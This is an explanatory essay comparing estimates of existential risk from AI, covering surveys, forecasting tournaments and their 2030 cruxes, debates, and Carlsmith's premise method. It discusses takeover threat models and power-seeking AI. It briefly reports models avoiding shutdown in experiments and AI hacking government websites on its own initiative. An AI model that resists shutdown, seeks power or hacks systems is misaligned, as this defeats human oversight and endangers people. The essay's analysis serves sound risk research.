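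A catastrophe of this size would still leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive. The superforecasters' medians in 2022 implied that one in six such catastrophes would lead to extinction. At that rate, the 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the rapid scenario would mean a less than 2 percent chance of extinction. This is not an estimate of existential risk, because it combines forecasts from two different groups and leaves out any takeover without mass death. But it shows how much less likely extinction can be than catastrophe.

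In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's estimate of the risk from AI with their estimate of the total risk. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30 percent in the slow one. Some forecasters argued that AI would by then be involved in almost every possible disaster, including wars and engineered diseases. By that reasoning, a catastrophe could count as "AI-related" even if no AI system had escaped human control.

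Experts and superforecasters agreed more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Members of the public gave 35 percent. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups about an event of this size, so their low tournament forecasts for extinction don't reflect general complacency about AI.

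### What happens when people answer in odds

Small probabilities are hard to express, and people's estimates can depend heavily on the format of the question. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 members of the public, all American college graduates, for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the organisers first listed events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

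The most likely explanation is that people had no number in mind before they read the question. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely looks for a number that seems small, which might be 1 or 2 percent on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, or 1 in a million after reading the examples about lightning and presidents. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had more effect.

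AI Impacts accepts that the effect deserves attention but doubts that it explains the researchers' 5 percent. Anyone who meant one in a million would presumably have entered 0 or 1 percent, and many researchers gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a misstated tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about the subject also gave slightly higher estimates. This is good evidence that researchers didn't misreport a firm belief, but weaker evidence that they had one. The follow-up covered only the public. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably have shifted less, but even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would turn 5 percent into less than 0.01 percent.

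The low answer is no more trustworthy than the high one. To justify an estimate of 1 in 30 million, a person would need a method that fails less than once in 30 million comparable judgments, and nobody has such a method for a new technology. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, and it happened. The experiment suggests that the untrained public's estimates carry almost no information, and it gives reason for caution about everyone else's.

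### Estimates from people already worried

Some of the highest estimates come from people who were already concerned about AI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on such risks, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

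These people know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but many of them chose their careers because they found the arguments convincing, which may bias their estimates upward. The question they were asked also did not mention AI, so the 25 percent includes nuclear war and engineered diseases. And they understood disempowerment in different ways. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future without human control as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

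People interested in the subject can give higher estimates even without special knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among people surveyed before an event on the topic at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the main AI Impacts one. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent. The Harvard question differed slightly, offered ranges to choose from, and was asked more than two years later, but the paper also points to the audience's self-selection.

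Every survey has this problem to some degree. About 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and the response rates for the AI Impacts and UCL surveys were 15 and 4 percent. Unlike the summit's organisers, those of the AI Impacts survey concealed the subject in the invitation and compared people who had thought about it with people who hadn't. The survey's median is the better guide to opinion among AI researchers in general, though that doesn't mean they are right and the safety specialists are wrong.

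### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk put the main AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10 percent. Nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the same share of the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 70 percent. When asked to pick the most likely cause from a list of four, the models usually chose loss of control.

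The models' answers are very weak evidence about the risk. Language models learn from human writing, which by 2026 included many published estimates of extinction from AI, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also shape how their models answer sensitive questions. Because the 241 models were trained on much the same text, their answers are closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 independent ones. Unlike the question put to researchers, Kauk's prompt also described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which may have affected the answers.

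More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. Kauk considers whether the higher estimates might reflect information the models have about their own abilities, but says the results don't show it. These models may just have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk will probably get a figure near 10 percent from each, and could mistake that for a consensus among human experts, who have never reached one.

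## Whether debate changes minds

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly moved experts on either side of the disagreement about superintelligent AI. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation by having a smaller group debate only AI.

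### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. In the tournament, all 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them.

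The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone did not count.

The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Moderators led about 35 video calls, each an hour long, between members of opposite camps, and the rest of the discussion took place on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

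| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so their views as a group hardly changed. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussion, so the skeptics' arguments may explain little of even the five-point drop.

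Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about issues much broader than AI.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' arguments largely as the opponents had themselves. For example, both groups wrote that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals.

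However, the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. People can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

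### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, learning what happened should narrow their disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

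One of the study's examples is a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. Her average future estimate is

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 percent

The average estimate a person expects to hold after hearing news has to equal her present estimate. If she expected the news to lower her estimate on average, she would have reason to lower it already.

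To score the crux, Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much each answer would change her forecast. For a change from *p* to *q*, the formula is

*K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This score is zero if the forecast stays the same. Weighting the two possible changes by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.562, so the crux provides about 5 percent of the information she lacks. The share is small, even though the event could cut her estimate by three-quarters, because she thinks the event is unlikely and because even at 6.2 percent she still wouldn't know whether there will be a catastrophe.

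A crux can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer. The best one for that purpose was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The study's typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, answered like this:

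| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake gave it 15 percent, which the study combines into 22 percent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the crux reduces the disagreement by 5.35 percent.

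The METR question closes so little of the gap between Blake and Yael partly because an alarming answer would push them further apart. Her estimate would rise by nearly eight percentage points, while his would hardly change. They would move closer only if METR found nothing, and then only because Yael would worry a little less. Several quiet years before 2030 would also be weak evidence about the seventy years after it. And the skeptics' estimates are too low for them to consistently expect a big increase. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of it later rising above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to the estimate they hold today.

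The wording may also have hidden some disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked whether avoiding shutdown meant that an AI would rent space from several cloud companies and run a copy of itself on each, or break into secured computing centres, which would be much harder. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine the second and become very worried, while a skeptic may imagine the first and be unconcerned.

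The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and to 2 percent if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Neither event would change the median skeptic's estimate. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. This can be reasonable, because when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence. But it means news that changes one group's estimates may not change the other's.

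### Which of the 2030 questions already have answers

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but events up to December 2026 have settled one and are relevant to several others. The percentages are each group's median forecast in 2023.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or another famous problem on a short list | 10% | 20% | yes, Navier–Stokes |
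| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | close, but "bug-free" is a strict test |
| A developer disables or destroys an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | arguable |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | not yet, as the federal framework is voluntary |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | open |

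On the mathematics question, the skeptics gave the correct answer twice the probability that the concerned did. This one result doesn't fit the idea that skeptics always underestimate AI. By the participants' own estimates, it also did little to settle the dispute. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent with a solution and about 24 percent without one, and the skeptics' median differed by only 0.02 percentage points between the two cases. A machine that proves theorems is evidence for premise 1 of the core argument, but most of these skeptics already accepted that very capable machines were coming.

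The question about disabling an AI system is closer to the real disagreement. The study's list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking on an AI's own initiative, which could cover the intrusions into government websites that preceded OpenAI's training pause in September 2026. But pausing work on new models may not count as disabling the model that misbehaved. If a panel decided that it did, the median skeptic would move to 0.2 percent and the median concerned participant to 30 percent.

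On METR's question, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Some models had avoided shutdown in experiments, but that is only one of the three abilities, and the question also requires tests that closely resemble real conditions.

People may also react to events differently from how they predicted. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some then lowered them because governments had begun to pay attention. Their forecasts also changed when they had more time to think. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour's work, the median was 17 percent, below where the group had started, perhaps because some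 expected the disasters to provoke a strong response. A skeptic who said in 2023 that a mathematical breakthrough wouldn't matter might therefore feel differently after seeing one.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' views were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The organisers asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

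| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians, so those for each period may not add up to the total. The concerned group expected the danger mostly in this century, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the whole millennium.

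Both the skeptics and the concerned participants expected powerful AI to arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

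The skeptics expected such a delay for several reasons. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and the last few percent of tasks may be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. People may also decide not to use what they have built. The median skeptic gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4 percent among the concerned.

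The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned gave this a 12 percent chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.02 percent. This disagreement is mainly about premises 2 and 4. The skeptics were slightly more worried that people's misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100, giving it a 4 percent chance compared with the concerned group's 2 percent.

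The thousand-year figures are easy to overrate. Counting more outcomes over a longer period raises a skeptic's estimate far more than that of someone who expects the crisis within decades, so the two groups' estimates were almost certain to move somewhat closer. Also, most evidence on how well people forecast comes from questions about the next two years. Still, these answers show that the skeptics didn't think AI was harmless. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But if they are right about the timing, later generations will have centuries to deal with most of the danger, which weakens the case for urgency in premise 5.

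The two groups also remained far apart when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1 percent for the median skeptic.

### A slow-changing world and a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from beliefs that have little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take longer to spread than their inventors expect, people respond to dangers, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents, and the concerned saw no reason why people should do better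 against more intelligent machines.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would continue to live safely alongside something much smarter than them.

Neither starting point settles the question. Most new technologies spread slowly, but none of them could do research. Humans wiped out many animals, but they needed food and land, and the animals had not designed them to be useful. The comparison shows that intelligence can be dangerous to those who have less of it, but it doesn't show that a designed machine will have the same goals as a human hunter.

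The groups also reasoned differently about long chains of events. Skeptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned tended to list everything that would have to go right for it to survive. A participant with the alias Teshi called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". The choice of list can affect the estimate more than the probability given to any item on it. If someone gives each of four independent conditions an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent if all four are needed for catastrophe, but about 94 percent if all four are needed for survival.

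The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a general difference in worldview, because the study didn't show whether the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

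Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. A skeptic can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with that record needs an argument with several steps to explain why it will happen. This seems right. A third reader agreed but thought it no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that an argument is probably not strong enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. That is a reasonable challenge to the concerned, although the same superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress.

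A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why discussion achieved so little. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the theorem shows that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who all know each other's current estimates and rationality, must end up with the same estimate. These participants knew each other's estimates, but they had started with different beliefs, and many doubted each other's reasoning. Under those conditions, even honest and well-informed people may still disagree after talking. New evidence about AI would do more, but only if both sides interpreted it in the same way, which they didn't always do. Ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make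 no difference.

### Audiences in Toronto and at Harvard

Audience members may be easier to persuade than people who have already taken a side. On 22 June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in front of an audience in Toronto. Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The audience swung 3 percentage points against the motion, according to the organisers' event page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, so LeCun and Mitchell won. Most of the audience still agreed with Tegmark and Bengio at the end.

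The 3-point swing at the Munk debate doesn't show how many people changed their minds, although Munk Debates announced that only 3 percent of the audience had. If 15 percent had moved one way and 12 percent the other, the swing would also be 3 points. Even the direction of the swing is uncertain, because the voting system apparently failed on the night and the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. If 500 people replied, chance alone could shift the result by about four points. The motion was also so vague that two people who both put the risk at 1 percent could have voted on opposite sides and cancelled each other out.

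The Harvard event of March 2026 moved its audience in the opposite direction. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

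Respondents' mean estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it. The question was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, which probably raised both figures. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
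|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event persuaded newcomers most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn, but they were also the least able to notice a weak argument or think of a reply that nobody gave. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

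Neither event shows which argument persuaded people. Field's reading experiment came closer because it compared different texts, but it was too small to give an answer.

### When a change of mind is evidence

An audience's change of mind is evidence for a claim only if that change would have been less likely had the claim been false. This condition largely holds when mathematicians accept a proof, because they can check each step. A public audience can't check whether a future machine would resist correction, so its verdict also depends on who speaks, how well, and what the listeners already know. The risk from AI was presumably much the same whether LeCun or Soares was speaking. Still, the Harvard result suggests that many people who haven't studied the argument find it plausible once they hear it, so those who were unconcerned before had not always considered and rejected it.

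The same caution applies to people who don't change their minds. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration may have kept their views because the arguments were weak, or because they gave too little weight to predictions of unprecedented events. Public argument can still be useful when the participants don't change their minds. Alexander's challenge to Steven Pinker in 2026 could have informed readers even if neither man had changed his.

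To find out whether debate brings people closer to the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes a test in which judges with either mainstream or skeptical views about Covid-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, while others heard a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The researchers could measure the judges' accuracy as well as whether they were persuaded.

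Nobody can run that test on the claim that superintelligence will end in catastrophe. The 2030 questions are the nearest substitute, because the answers will show which group better predicted the next few years of AI. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record to 2030 should add to the credibility of someone's forecast for 2100.

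## Estimating the risk premise by premise

Two people with very different estimates of P(doom) may agree about most of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and a single number can't show where they disagree. Some researchers have therefore split the argument into steps, estimated how likely each one is, and multiplied the results.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Such a system need not be superintelligent, because it has to excel at only some tasks.

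Carlsmith asked what would happen by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
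4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The total is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith had reasons for doubt at each step. On the second premise, he thought that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without any system that plans. On the third, developers only need a machine that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, though he expected one that behaves well in every possible situation to be very hard to build. He also thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far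 short of ending human control.

Moderate disagreements about two of the premises can change the total a lot. It rises to 11.6 percent if the third and fifth are each 60 percent likely instead of 40, and falls to 1.3 percent if they are each 20 percent likely. Carlsmith got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. About a year later, in May 2022, he raised it to more than 10 percent, about double. Since he had already said the estimate was unstable, the increase needn't reflect dramatic new evidence.

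He also gave two reasons to distrust the whole exercise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

### Where the reviewers and superforecasters disagreed

Other people then assigned their own probabilities to the premises and reached very different totals. Nate Soares put the total risk at more than 77 percent. He gave an 85 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2070, a 95 percent chance that safe ones would be much harder to build, and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe after that. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticises spending on AI safety, put the total at less than one in a million.

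Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have a group of them estimate the probability of the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives their median estimates from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
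| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, but the superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises. Multiplied together, the probabilities for those premises come to 42 percent for them and 21 percent for him. For the last three, the product is 0.5 percent for them and 25 percent for him. So the superforecasters expected people to build powerful machines that are hard to make safe, but also to contain the damage. They largely accepted premises 1 and 2 of the core argument and doubted premises 3 and 4.

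Their 40 percent for the last premise is partly a moral judgment, because someone could think a future run by machines might still be good. Carlsmith considers this more a philosophical question than a forecasting one, and he was less willing to defer to superforecasters on it. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe by definition can omit this premise.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to only about 0.2 percent, although their overall estimate was 1 percent. The product of a group's median answers can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people estimate two premises, and their answers are 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. The median for each premise is 20 percent, so the medians multiply to 4 percent, but two of the three people have answers that multiply to 9 percent.

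Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he didn't know how far to trust their record on such distant questions. But he conceded that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried. That is the right rule, and people on both sides of this debate often ignore it when a survey contradicts their view.

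### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Soares and others also object to the method, arguing that splitting any claim into many steps drives down its estimated probability. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith's report describes several ways it can happen.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of the premises is that people are reluctant to give very high ones. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any premise can't get a total above about 53 percent from six premises, or 35 percent from ten, even if she is practically certain of the conclusion.

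People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. If companies have strong incentives to build these systems, and safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones, then serious accidents are much more likely than they look today. Carlsmith says he raised his fourth probability for this reason, but it is hard to know whether he raised it enough.

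The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premise probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

In a reply under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answers that leaving a claim whole has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things would have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent, and the product was again about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

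In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith should have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how likely it is to avoid catastrophe by 2070. If people get to 2070 without a disaster but still don't know how to make powerful AI safe, that outcome counts as a success in Carlsmith's total, though the danger would remain.

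Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, that estimates like Carlsmith's are too high. Bates points out that people are often unsure of each probability by a factor of ten or more, which makes averages misleading. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 2 percent or 50 percent. The average for each is 26 percent, so the product of the averages is about 7 percent. But the four possible combinations give risks of 0.04, 1, 1 and 25 percent, so in three cases out of four the risk is 1 percent or less. Bates's best estimate was about 1.6 percent.

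This is a useful way to describe uncertainty, but it doesn't make the 7 percent estimate wrong. Someone who has to decide now, and can't find out which of the four cases is real, should still act as if the risk were 7 percent and take precautions because one of the four cases is bad.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list the ways in which humanity could survive and ask how likely each of them is to fail:

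- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity survives if any one of these works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. As with Carlsmith's premises, each probability is conditional on the earlier possibilities having failed. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which machines govern but leave people free in their private lives doesn't count, although most definitions of disempowerment would include it.

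Their table of imaginary estimators shows how widely the answers can vary. The figures are each person's chance that the story works.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
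| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, because a lower estimate requires great confidence in at least some of the stories. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must have a combined 75 percent chance of saving it when both plateaus fail, just to keep the risk at 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think that much confidence is hard to justify. Trends in AI progress are evidence against a technical plateau, and a ban would need the agreement of every country that could gain by breaking it. Machines might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work for a very long time without a serious failure.

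The last point depends on their time frame of a few thousand years. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate stops at 2070, so it doesn't measure the same thing as theirs.

The method is useful even to someone who distrusts the numbers, because people who rely on different stories should act differently. Someone who puts her hope in oversight should work to prevent accidents, but if she puts it in a ban, preventing them could backfire, because an accident might be what persuades people to support one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so AI isn't banned, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They don't recommend letting accidents happen, but they want people to be ready to use one to push for a ban.

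The choice of method can change the estimate even when a person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone has no firm views and assigns a 50 percent probability to each premise and each story. She gets a risk of about 1.6 percent from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25 percent from the four survival stories. The second figure is four times the first only because she multiplied four numbers instead of six.

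In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung recommends estimating the risk both by listing ways humanity could survive and by listing ways it could be destroyed. He treats the first estimate as an upper bound, because anyone listing ways to survive will probably miss some and so overestimate the risk. The second is a lower bound, since missing some ways to be destroyed makes the risk look too low. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

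His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. In the even-chance example, adding this as a fifth story halves the higher figure to 3.1 percent, and adding a second, equally likely route to destruction doubles the lower figure to the same value. Real estimates won't match exactly, but they should get closer as the lists get longer.

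In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party. You think of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list. This comparison is too generous to their method, because people have learned from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has that kind of experience with machines more capable than people.

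How the question is framed may matter as much as the arithmetic. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes how the method assumes destruction and asks what could prevent it, much like the "default-failure" approach of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. A skeptic can fairly reject that starting point because it assumes powerful AI is deadly unless something intervenes.

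### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such estimates. They say that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

People usually estimate a risk by counting similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, but there is no comparable set of past cases for a takeover by superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI so far in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through those deaths would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would reflect today's technology, not the kind people fear.

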